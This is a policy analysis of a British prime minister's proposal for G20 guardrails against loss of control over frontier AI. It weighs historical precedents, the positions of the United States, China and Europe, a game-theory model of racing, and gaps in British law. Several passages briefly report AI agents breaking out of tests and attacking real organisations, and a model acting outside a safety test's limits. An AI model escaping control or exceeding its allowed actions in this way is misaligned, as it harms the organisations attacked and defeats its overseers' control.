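Enikos reports that Burnham hopes to follow the model of Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20. Brown's summit took place in London on 2 April 2009, six and a half months after the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. The leaders announced support worth $1.1 trillion: $500 billion for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to lend, $250 billion in new IMF reserves for its members, $250 billion to finance trade and $100 billion in lending by development banks. Governments had already promised some of this money. The leaders also agreed to regulate the largest hedge funds and to act against tax havens.

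The summit's most lasting product was the Financial Stability Board. The G7, a group of rich democracies, had set up a small forum of financial authorities in 1999. In 2009 the G20 renamed it, strengthened its mandate and expanded it to include every G20 member, among them China, India and Brazil. The Board can't make law or fine anyone. It coordinates national regulators, organises reviews of how members are carrying out their commitments, and reports to the G20. Since 2011 it has published a list of the banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system. National regulators require those banks to hold extra capital.

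The Board's history shows how a non-binding agreement can have legal effects. Leaders make a promise, a standing body turns it into standards, and governments write the standards into their own laws. This process can be slow. Britain's regulator scheduled most of the last package of post-crisis bank-capital rules for January 2027, nearly eighteen years after the London summit.

G20 members did much worse at keeping other promises of the time. In November 2008 the group's leaders pledged not to raise new trade barriers for a year. By March 2009 the World Bank had counted 17 members that had introduced measures restricting trade. They were under pressure at home to protect jobs and faced few consequences for breaking the pledge.

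Burnham's position is weaker than Brown's was in 2009. Every leader then could already see banks failing and unemployment rising, and each needed the others to act, because one country's spending or bank rescue helped its neighbours. AISI's directors, by contrast, told Burnham they were "highly uncertain" about their warning. Some governments also see AI as a contest they might win, and a country that expects to win has less reason to slow down.

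Brown's governments also had more power over the industry. Banks needed public money to survive, so ministers could attach conditions to it, whereas frontier developers don't need rescuing and many governments are competing to attract their data centres. Bank supervisors had decades of experience and the legal power to close a bank, while few countries have a comparable authority for AI. Brown knew the subject unusually well after ten years as Chancellor. Enikos reports that Burnham admitted he at first needed persuading to give AI its own Cabinet minister, and that more technically minded colleagues responded with scorn on WhatsApp to his remark about how fast the issue had grown. Burnham will need good advisers for any negotiation.

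*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a report by Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, argues that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. It therefore recommends that governments prepare for one by building back-channels like the "red phones" of the Cold War and networks of experts who already know one another. It also recommends better exchange of information with AI companies, which control most of the data on what the systems can do and how they fail.

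There is at least one partial exception. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut the chemicals that caused it, before most of the expected harm to people had occurred. A few companies made the chemicals, just as a few make frontier AI. But scientists could measure the hole, and the largest producer, DuPont, was working on substitutes. There is no measurement that clear for loss of control over AI, and no substitute that would give companies the same profits with less risk. The warning signs in AISI's letter might persuade governments to prepare, but they are probably too uncertain to persuade a reluctant government to accept costly limits.

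An existing network of national AI institutes could grow as the Financial Stability Board did. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network, which was founded in 2024 and compares methods for testing models. It met in Seoul in July and completed its first guidance on best practice. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Eight of the ten belong to the G20. China is not a member, just as it did not belong to the board's predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, until 2009.

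Burnham could ask the G20 to give this network a mandate, a small permanent staff and new members. This would be easier than founding an institution, and it would avoid some of the American objection to new regulators, because the network doesn't regulate anyone. Including China would be difficult, because testing models for their ability to hack or help build weapons involves secrets that the American and British institutes would not want to share with Beijing. A network that included China would probably have to limit its work to methods of testing and leave the results to smaller groups.

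### What became of earlier AI promises

Governments and companies have made international promises about AI almost every year since 2023.

| Meeting | Who took part or agreed | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and governments should study the risks together |
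| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20, including some from China | Publish safety frameworks, set limits on risk, and not develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep within those limits |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India but not the United States or Britain | AI should be inclusive, open, ethical, safe and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Voluntary cooperation to spread AI's benefits and make it secure and trustworthy |
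| Geneva, July 2026 | All 193 UN members, in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Discussion informed by a new scientific panel, with no agreed rules |

At Bletchley, governments mainly promised to learn, and they did much of what they had promised. Britain turned its AI taskforce into AISI, and other countries founded institutes of their own. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led an international report on AI safety that was first published in full in January 2025. On the summit's last day, Britain also sought a more demanding agreement from the leading AI companies and a smaller group of governments, without China. They agreed that governments should have a role in testing frontier models before and after release. That testing depended on the companies' goodwill, and by this September Anthropic was reportedly withholding a model from AISI.

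The Seoul commitments remain the most specific that frontier developers have made together at a summit, and the results are mixed. The companies promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR found that twelve of the twenty companies had such a policy. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing the model's safety information. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments.

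The hardest promise in the Seoul text was not to develop a model whose risks were too high, because a company that keeps it may fall behind one that does not. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its framework a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It argued that stopping alone would achieve little if its rivals carried on. This record is disappointing for voluntary promises, but it is also the best argument for Burnham's plan, since companies that won't stop alone might agree to stop together. The easier promise, to publish frameworks, has lasted better. California now requires large developers to publish one, and its legislators turned a common voluntary practice into law faster than bank regulators did after 2009.

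*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the summit as being about signalling a commitment to accelerating AI, and judges that the appetite for significant regulation had waned. The British government declined to sign the summit's statement, saying it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. That was a fair complaint, and other governments could make the same one about Burnham's four guardrails as they stand. The New Delhi summit's statement a year later had many more signatories, including the United States, but it required little of them.

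The G7's experience is another warning. Its members launched the Hiroshima process in 2023 to guide developers of advanced AI, and later added a framework for companies to report what they are doing. Tanner and colleagues note that ministers updated the framework this May, but that the leaders' texts from the Évian summit in June did not mention the process. The work had not ended, but leaders had turned to other issues, such as child safety. The same could happen to the Manchester Compact when Britain's one-year presidency ends and the next host takes over.

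The UN's efforts have the widest membership but the least power. Its scientific panel has 40 members and is co-chaired by Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate. The panel's first report describes a dilemma that applies equally to Burnham: policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The co-chairs made no recommendations, to keep the panel's evidence out of politics. The panel's mandate lasts three years, but the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss its findings, has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Participants in a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were mostly positive about the Geneva session, but some found it abstract and were unsure where it would lead.

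The New York session falls six months before the Manchester summit. Burnham could use it to show a draft to countries outside the G20, many of which will use frontier AI without any say in how companies build it. In the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and public services) first, while most other groups put safety first. Burnham may therefore have to offer these countries such help in return for their support on safety. His offer of AISI's expertise to other countries is a modest start.

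Across these meetings, governments were best at keeping promises they had assigned to a specific organisation with staff and a deadline. The Manchester Compact has a deadline for agreement, but Burnham has not proposed an organisation to oversee it after the summit.

### A weak text for all or a stronger one for some?

The G20 decides by consensus, so it can adopt nothing stricter than its most reluctant member will accept. Turobov (2025), a Cambridge researcher, analysed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that their passages on AI never use the language of competition, race or rivalry. He takes this as a sign that the G20 has quietly built up cooperation and kept it apart from the contest between the great powers. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that members would agree on anything difficult. Any member can strike out a phrase it dislikes, so a consensus text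 would contain little talk of rivalry however fierce the rivalry was.

The alternative is a stronger agreement among the governments that want one. There is some demand for it. In September, more than 20 leaders backed a call from Norway and Finland for mandatory safety testing, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The Norwegian news agency NTB reported that the countries behind the call include Germany and Canada, both G20 members. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued in October that middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so.

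A second article from the same institute, *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), points to the limits of such a coalition. It argues that Britain can use its presidency to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, but that it needs the United States and China to join. The UN panel's figures support this. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has roughly 15%. A strict agreement without either country would cover about 10% of that computing power. Adding only China would raise the share to about 25%, while adding only the United States would raise it to about 85%. These shares are only a rough guide to who can build a frontier model, but they suggest that America's absence would do far more damage than China's.

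Countries that refuse to sign are a bigger problem for an agreement on loss of control than for most agreements. If a country refuses to sign an agreement on, say, labelling AI-generated pictures, the agreement still works in the countries that did sign. But an AI system that escaped its developers' control in one country could do harm everywhere, including in the countries that signed.

But a coalition could do useful work without both powers, so Krasodomski's condition is too strong if it means that nothing is worth doing without them. Members could pool their testing staff, share incident reports and agree on what to do in an emergency. They could also require tests before companies sell a model in their markets, which together are large enough for American developers to care about. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain can regulate at least one leading developer under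 its own law. But a coalition would have little control over the case that worries Burnham most, in which an American or Chinese company uses a model only internally, in its own country, to build the next one.

Getting Washington and Beijing "on board" could also mean that they sign detailed commitments, accept a general principle, or just allow their experts to work on the standards. They have agreed on a narrow principle before. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was short and included no way to check compliance, but both governments understood exactly what it ruled out. The principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" is much broader, and each government could interpret it to suit itself.

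According to Enikos's summary of Politico's analysis, Britain must first win consensus on technical standards for developing advanced AI, with the four guardrails as a general basis. It has to do this while dealing with American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements inside its own government and warnings from technology companies. Starting with technical standards is sensible because American experts already work with their British counterparts on testing methods, and voluntary standards do not require the new regulators that Washington opposes. But the analysis also describes the plan as an attempt to unite rich countries around common standards, and the G20 includes India, Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa. Any of them could refuse consensus if they see the standards as the work of rich countries. China could offer them its own new AI organisation, which has attracted 29 countries,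 as an alternative.

Burnham could seek both kinds of agreement. Britain got both at Bletchley, with a general declaration that China signed and a more demanding statement on testing for a smaller group. In Manchester, all the members could adopt a short text on human control and have the network of institutes develop standards. Willing governments could then sign an annex with specific duties, such as reporting incidents by a deadline and giving independent experts access to models before release. Reluctant governments might sign the short text, take the credit and ignore the annex. Britain could reduce this risk by publishing each year which governments had signed each text.

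Companies could sign the annex too, as they signed the commitments in Seoul. This might be the best way to include American developers if their government refused to make the annex's duties compulsory. Altman and Amodei have both called for shared safety measures, and a company might accept stricter terms if its main rivals accepted them at the same time. Companies could still withdraw, as Anthropic did from its own pledge. If the White House actively opposed the annex, few of them would want to sign, because the American government is a major customer and the authority most able to restrict their business.

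## How have other governments responded?

By 5 December, neither the American nor the Chinese government appeared to have replied publicly to Burnham. He needs the support of both, because companies in those two countries build nearly all frontier models. Both had made their views fairly clear before he spoke. Donald Trump rejects international guardrails, although he has asked American companies to accept some voluntary ones at home. Chinese officials often call for AI that people can control, but they want the rules made at the United Nations.

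The closest thing to a Chinese response was a short item from the state news agency Xinhua, *Le PM britannique exhorte les nations à maintenir l'IA sous contrôle humain* (2026), which reported Burnham's warning and his principle of human control without any official comment. It left out the G20 and the Manchester Compact, the parts of the plan that would need China's agreement, but little can be inferred from an omission in a news item of a few paragraphs. The Associated Press report on ABC News contrasted Burnham's alarm with Trump's aim of beating China in AI, but the Trump remark it quoted was from September.

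### What the United States objects to

Trump's officials opposed international AI rules long before Burnham took office. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, written that December, describes the thinking behind this position. Many people in Washington believe that global cooperation simply helps China, that multilateral institutions dilute American influence, and that a country that leads on innovation doesn't need to lead on rules.

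The administration took this position into its G20 presidency. On 1 September 2026, a White House official said the United States would press the other members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. The Next Web called the argument procedural, because Washington was asking other governments not to create bodies that could write rules, rather than proposing rules of its own. The position is effective because the G20 works by consensus, so a member can block a new body by withholding its agreement.

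Trump himself was blunter, posting in September that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that America had one. He also wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". A few hours later, Burnham asked the same assembly for "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. The Press Association's report, published by Hits Radio as *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, described the two men as on a collision course.

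Most researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. It has renamed its counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. So Trump was rejecting limits on the whole industry, not only on AI far more capable than people. An American official who praises super intelligence is also not necessarily welcoming the kind of AI that worries Burnham.

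*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026), an opinion piece from that week, describes the White House and its allies as almost alone in wanting American AI to accelerate without ground rules from governments. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and Gold thought that even Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, sounded different.

The administration is less hands-off at home. Dylan Welch's German Marshall Fund article points out that it has set up a review of new models before their release, which is voluntary in name but which Welch calls strident. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds that federal policy has moved from a market-driven approach towards state influence over every layer of the technology, mainly to win the race with China, and that this brings American policy closer to the Chinese model.

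If that is right, Trump and Burnham disagree more about which governments should have power over AI than about whether governments should have it. Trump's remark about a strong president fits this reading, since it leaves room for controls that an American president decides on and can drop. A compact that relied on each government to check its own companies would be easier for him to accept than one with foreign inspectors, but it would give other countries less assurance.

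### What the G20's ministers agreed in September

The United States got most of what it wanted from the G20's innovation ministers, who met in North Carolina on 1 and 2 September. According to the Washington Examiner, their statement covered pro-innovation policies, worker training, intellectual property, standards, and investment in AI supply chains. TechRepublic reports that all the members backed principles that favour using existing sector regulators over creating new ones for AI, and addressing demonstrated harms over hypothetical risks. Forkast, a trade publication, calls these the Carolina Principles. They are not binding, and G20 leaders are due to review them in Miami.

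Britain was among the governments that agreed. Less than three months later, its Prime Minister told MPs that the world urgently needed guardrails against AI that builds its own successors, a danger that has not yet caused any demonstrated harm. An American negotiator could fairly cite Britain's earlier agreement and ask Burnham why the country had changed its position.

Burnham can reasonably answer that loss of control is already a demonstrated harm on a small scale, because AI agents broke out of tests and attacked real organisations in July, and that he wants to stop it growing. His second guardrail would also help governments apply the September principles. Governments can't base rules on demonstrated harms unless somebody tells them when harm occurs, and companies know about most incidents first.

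The preference for existing regulators is harder to overcome. It makes sense for AI that reads medical scans or approves loans, because health and banking regulators already exist. But no sector regulator is responsible for a model that an AI company uses only internally to design its next one. Under a strict reading of the September text, nobody would oversee this use of AI, which worries Burnham most.

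G20 language is not binding, but it can matter because, as The Next Web observes, national regulators cite it when they decide how far they may go. If the leaders endorse the principles in Miami on 14 or 15 December, Burnham will begin his presidency two weeks after his speech with a new text that conflicts with that speech.

Burnham should not read too much into the signatures, though. Canada signalled before the meeting that it would argue for balancing innovation with public safety. It then accepted the American principles, and less than three weeks later it joined Norway and Finland's call for mandatory testing of frontier models. Germany did the same. Governments that sign a mild text to avoid a quarrel may still want a stronger one, and part of his task is to find out how many do.

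### Does the White House Accord bring America closer?

A week after his UN speech, Trump signed a safety agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September, consists of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

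A White House task force on AI adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December its leaders met the AI companies and set the first deadlines for the four central goals of a "nonbinding accord", according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes the news site Semafor. By 31 December each company should have both an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies also set a January date for reviews by their boards.

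The meeting took place three days after Burnham's speech, but nothing suggests that it was a response to him, and the Accord was already two months old. His diplomats can still use it, because an American president has now signed a document that overlaps with part of the British list.

| Burnham's guardrail | Nearest dated goal in the Accord | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Minimum standards for internal controls | Nobody has yet published the standards, so they may or may not cover AI that does AI research |
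| Openness and incident reports | None | No date for telling governments or the public about incidents |
| Independent checks | An outside auditor for each company | The company hires the auditor |
| Public benefit, and keeping AI from bad actors | None | Internal controls might cover misuse, depending on the standards |

The overlap is greatest on independent checks. Until September the six companies had made no shared commitment to the White House to let in auditors, and some were much less open to outsiders than Anthropic and OpenAI. If all six hire competent auditors and give them good access, the third guardrail will be partly in place at most of the leading American developers before Britain's presidency has properly begun.

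A company can sign a contract with an auditor in the four weeks between the meeting and the deadline, but no auditor could examine a frontier developer in that time. The contract terms matter most, especially whether auditors can see models that stay inside the company, whether they can publish their findings, and whether the company can dismiss them for reporting bad news. METR's work at Anthropic has shown how much depends on such terms. It isn't clear whether the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI already work with would count as auditors under the Accord. If they would, those two companies might have to change very little.

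The companies also face no penalty for missing a date, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). They still have some reason to comply, because the government buys their products and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, helps lead the task force. An intelligence chief can cause problems for a company without fining it. But this pressure depends on what the White House wants at the time, so other governments can't rely on it.

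On the whole, the Accord brings American policy closer to Burnham's on what companies should do, but hardly at all on who should make the agreement. A fairly obvious approach would be for Britain to ask the G20 to adopt the Accord's goals for every country's frontier developers, then add incident reports to them. Trump might like to see his own agreement spread abroad, and he would have trouble arguing that auditors are harmless at American companies but dangerous at Chinese ones. The risk is that negotiators would go no further than the Accord, leaving Burnham with a promise that the main American companies had already made.

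American policy could also change during Britain's year. On the day of the ministers' statement, Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* that the administration was asking the world to follow its lead on AI while divided about it at home. Trump himself was hard to predict in September, when he declared guardrails unnecessary and then signed some within a few weeks. Burnham may find officials in Washington who agree with him, but he can't know whether their view will still prevail next November.

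The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November's midterm elections, which might lead Congress to send Trump more AI regulation in 2027, according to Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, wants the Democrats to take up an AI Kill Switch Act and an AI Incident Reporting Act. Judging by their names, these would address much the same issues as Burnham's first two guardrails. The group's own polling before the election found that 81% of voters wanted candidates who supported AI safety, though a question like that is easy to agree with.

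Trump had threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house. A bill might still pass, because AI is one of the few subjects on which members of both parties often agree. An American law on incident reports would help Burnham more than a sentence about them in a G20 statement, because the law would bind the companies that build most frontier models. A British proposal could give the law's supporters in Congress a useful example.

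### What China is offering

China's government could readily accept Burnham's core principle, because it has already published a very similar one. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called on countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Chinese officials have since repeated the idea. On 15 September, a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, about the American executives who wanted to slow AI down. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that Guo called for prompt safeguards to stop AI getting out of control, and said no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. On 14 September, Chinese authorities had released the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, with an updated classification of risks and recommended countermeasures.

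This is closer to Burnham's language than anything Trump has said. But when Chinese officials call for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", they also mean state control over what AI tells people. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". CERRE describes private firms in China as effectively subordinate to the state's objectives. An agreement that didn't specify which humans should be in control would suit the Chinese government very well, but leave some other signatories uncomfortable with what they had endorsed.

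The larger disagreement is about where governments should make the rules. Guo said China supports the UN as the main channel. Britain has one of 193 votes there, and many developing countries are friendly to China. But in the G20 next year, Britain will chair the meetings and write the drafts.

China has also founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. On 16 July, 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, with its headquarters in China. Li Qiang, the Chinese premier, had proposed it a year earlier as a way to share AI's benefits more widely. The signatories equal about 15% of the UN's membership, a modest start for a global body. Founding a separate organisation is also slightly at odds with the claim that the UN should be the main channel.

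China's approach appeals to poorer countries because many of them want help with AI more than they want safety rules. China can offer them models that anyone may download, along with training and equipment. AISI's expertise, by contrast, is useful mainly to governments that already have AI systems to test.

Chinese officials have not said what they would want from a Manchester Compact, so what follows is partly guesswork. China would probably want an equal part in the drafting, and no clause that treats it as one of the "bad actors" from whom developers must keep their models. It would like relief from American restrictions on advanced chips, although Britain has no power to grant that. It would also want Chinese companies to be free to keep publishing their models' weights, which is how they have won many of their foreign users. A strict version of Burnham's first or fourth guardrail would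 stop them from publishing the weights of the most capable models.

Other governments have several reasons to distrust the offer. China is behind in computing power, so a slowdown in frontier AI development would give its companies time to catch up. Its laboratories are harder for outsiders to inspect, and foreigners can't easily tell a private company's decision from the state's. Britain also has a more specific reason, because its National Cyber Security Centre forecast in its annual report that China was "highly likely" to use AI routinely in hacking by 2028, and called China the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge Britain faces.

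China replied on 4 November, less than four weeks before Burnham's speech. Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, called the accusation speculative and a pretext to curb China's AI development, according to Xinhua's *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK* (2026). She said it hurt Britain's credibility as a partner on AI security, and repeated that the UN should write any new rules.

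That directly challenged Burnham's idea of Britain as an honest broker. He had opened his pitch at the UN with "We are America's closest ally", which reassures Washington but gives Beijing a reason to doubt Britain's neutrality. He can't withdraw the warning about hacking if his own experts believe it. The best he can do is keep hacking separate from the talks on AI, just as Cold War governments negotiated over nuclear weapons with countries that were spying on them.

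Xi told Burnham in a phone call on 8 September that China and the UK had more common interests than differences, and named technology as one area where they could cooperate. Burnham's office said he also raised Hong Kong, human rights and Russia's war in Ukraine (Reuters, *Xi tells UK's Burnham they have more common interests than differences*, 2026).

### The talks between Trump and Xi

The United States and China are also talking to each other without Britain. Xi visited Washington in late September, his first US state visit since 2015. Just before the summit, Welch wrote that expectations for AI should be low because the two sides had different priorities, politics and business models, and their recent talks had mostly produced frustration. Welch still wanted them to use the meeting to build channels they would need once the dangers became harder to ignore.

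At their summit, Trump and Xi extended a trade truce and promised to keep talking about AI, but did not resolve their dispute over Taiwan, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump-XI Summit Extends Trade Truce and Sets AI Dialogue, Leaves Taiwan Unresolved* (2026). Much of the summit took place off camera. Their promise to talk does not limit either country's AI, and either government can let it lapse the next time they quarrel over tariffs.

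Regular meetings between American and Chinese officials could still help Burnham. The officials can find out which wording both governments would accept, and Britain could put it into a G20 draft that neither power would want to propose itself. But if the two governments made real progress, they might prefer to settle the matter between themselves, as they have with trade, and leave the G20 only to endorse their text. Burnham would presumably accept that if the text were good, but the middle powers might not, since they would have had no part in it.

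### Europe and the middle powers

Burnham's most natural supporters are governments that use frontier AI but build little of it, because they would suffer from a serious accident and gain little from winning the race. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Storbritannia vil lede utvikling av globale KI-standarder* reports that Norway and Finland launched their call the day before Burnham's UN speech, and that Ireland was among the countries that joined. The mandatory tests they want go well beyond what Burnham has proposed. Some of his likely allies may therefore find the four guardrails too weak, though he has not had to deal with this while most of the attention has been on Trump.

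The EU agrees with much of Burnham's list and has already put parts of it into law. Besides requiring incident reports, its AI Act makes developers of the most powerful models assess their risks, and lets the European Commission examine the models and fine the developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. By the September meeting, The Next Web noted, Europe had already built what the Americans were arguing against. The ministers' statement, which favoured existing regulators, was probably easy for Brussels to accept because the EU already has one.

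The British and EU approaches differ mostly in whether they are compulsory. AISI's standards look likely to be voluntary, while the Commission has legal duties to enforce. European officials could reasonably worry that companies would use a loose global compact to argue for weakening the Act, on the grounds that they shouldn't have to obey a strict rule in Europe when the G20 has agreed to a gentler one. Forkast's description of the Carolina Principles as a deliberate counterweight to European regulation supports that concern. Burnham could address it by writing into the compact that it sets a minimum and does not replace stricter laws.

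Europe's governments also have industries to protect. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act and argued for codes of conduct instead, partly because France and Germany had young AI companies that hoped to compete with American ones. Those companies still trail the leading developers. Duties that apply only to the most capable models would mostly fall on their American and Chinese rivals, so supporting Burnham poses less risk to European industry than supporting the Act did.

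Asian governments have taken quite different approaches to AI. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes the technology and contains no penalties. South Korea's Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and manage their risks. India's November 2025 guidelines rely on existing laws. Japan and India would probably be more comfortable with voluntary standards than with new legal duties. India has also long disliked technology agreements that rich countries write and others must follow, and its diplomats usually cite the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example.

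At the G7 summit in Évian in June, the heads of leading AI companies sat among the heads of government and proposed a common framework for setting standards, in which the companies would share some of the responsibility for oversight. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended that the leaders accept, provided that governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable. Burnham's plan to start with technical standards resembles the companies' offer, and the same conditions would improve it.

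Joining Burnham is also risky for these countries. They buy most of their AI from American companies and compete for American data centres, and many depend on the United States for their defence. A government may fully agree with the compact and still decide that a dispute with Trump over AI is not worth risking a tariff. This is another reason to expect governments to express support early but delay firm commitments until the US position is clearer.

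### Would restraint hand the lead to a rival?

The main argument against any agreement of this kind is that if one country slows its AI companies down and another does not, the other will be first to gain the enormous economic and military power AI could bring. By this reasoning, a responsible government should not slow down, however worried it is. Trump makes this argument about China, and Amodei, who does want to pace development, uses a version of it to explain why he would not stop altogether. Chinese officials similarly suspect that Western talk of safety is a device to keep China behind.

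The reply is that nobody may win the race, because an AI system that escaped human control would have no reason to spare the country that built it. Both countries have had small warnings. Besides the American cases, Welch cites a report that Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had acted outside the limits of a safety test.

Both arguments can be right, and a simple model shows when each outweighs the other. Suppose two countries can each race or hold back. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both make the same choice, neither gains an advantage. Racing also creates a risk of losing control of AI, in which case each country would lose 100. That risk is *p* if one country races, *q* if both do, and zero if both hold back.

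If the rival holds back, racing is worth 10 − 100*p* and holding back is worth 0, so a country should race when *p* is below 10%. If the rival races, racing is worth −100*q* and holding back is worth −10 − 100*p*, so a country should race when *q* exceeds *p* by less than 10 percentage points. The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them:

| Risk if one races (*p*) | Risk if both race (*q*) | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races |
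|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | Race | Race |
| 15% | 20% | Hold back | Race |
| 15% | 30% | Hold back | Hold back |

In the first row, both countries race and each expects to lose 8, though both would do better by holding back. An agreement would help them, but each would be tempted to cheat. In the second row, each country wants to do whatever the other does, so an agreement could last if each side were confident the other was keeping it. In the third row, a sensible government would hold back even if the other did not, so the argument from competition fails.

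Competition is a good argument against one country holding back alone, unless the danger is very high, but a much weaker argument against countries holding back together. The reply that loss of control harms everyone changes what governments do only if they think the danger is large, which is why evidence like that in AISI's letter matters so much. Burnham and his advisers are in effect trying to persuade other leaders that they are in the second row. Trump, who has called warnings of existential danger a hoax, would put both *p* and *q* near zero, and at those values racing is the right choice whatever China does.

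The model treats a loss of control as one shared disaster, but the incidents so far have hurt particular victims, such as Hugging Face, and did not harm anyone else. The reply therefore works best for the extreme case, which has the least evidence. The model also assumes both governments agree about the risk. If one believes the first row and the other the second, the worried one will make concessions and the confident one will take advantage of them. Persuading only the cautious countries could then make an agreement worse for them.

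The argument from competition also treats racing and holding back as governments' only choices, and much of what Burnham wants is neither. A company loses very little time by reporting an incident within three days or letting an auditor watch a training run. The US government seems to accept this, since it has asked the six American companies to hire auditors while telling them to beat China. The argument does apply to delays, limits on capability and bans on AI running its own development. Burnham has not explicitly asked for any of these, although the first guardrail may require one of them if "always" is taken seriously.

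## Does Britain apply at home what it asks of others?

Britain has no law written for frontier AI, and it does not legally require frontier developers to report AI incidents or let in outside auditors. Ministers learn most of what they know about new models from what companies share voluntarily. Burnham is asking other governments for more than his own has put into law. When the Liaison Committee asked him about an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first.

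### What the law requires now

General law does bind AI companies. A developer that handles personal data must report a serious breach to the regulator within 72 hours, and hacking with an AI tool is the same crime as hacking without one. But as the Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the laws that could apply to AI do so mainly once someone uses a system, which leaves responsibility with the user rather than the designer. Regulators can't test a model before release or block one they think too dangerous.

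| Guardrail | What binds developers | What some do voluntarily | What Britain lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Nothing specific to frontier models | Publish safety frameworks, as they promised in Seoul | A power to stop a model; rules for training and internal use |
| Openness and incident reports | Reports of serious personal-data breaches | Publish accounts of incidents | A duty to report AI incidents; better protection for whistleblowers |
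| Independent checks | Nothing specific to frontier models | Give AISI models to test | A right for public testers to demand a model |
| Public benefit, and keeping AI from bad actors | Data protection, equality and consumer law, mostly at the point of use | Restrict access to dangerous capabilities | A duty on developers to prevent harm |

Most of the last column comes from the ten gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified on 18 November, twelve days before Burnham's speech. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the government disagree about safety. The lack of guaranteed action may be the worst of these weaknesses. If AISI tested a model and thought it unsafe, it could tell the company and ministers, and ministers could complain in public, but the company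 could still release the model the next day.

Byrne, who chairs the committee, wrote after the hearing that its report had set out many of the principles Burnham adopted. This is true of the aims, but the committee also wanted law to back them. It thought Britain might need a combination of targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. Ministers customarily have two months to reply, until about mid-January.

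### What AISI can and cannot do

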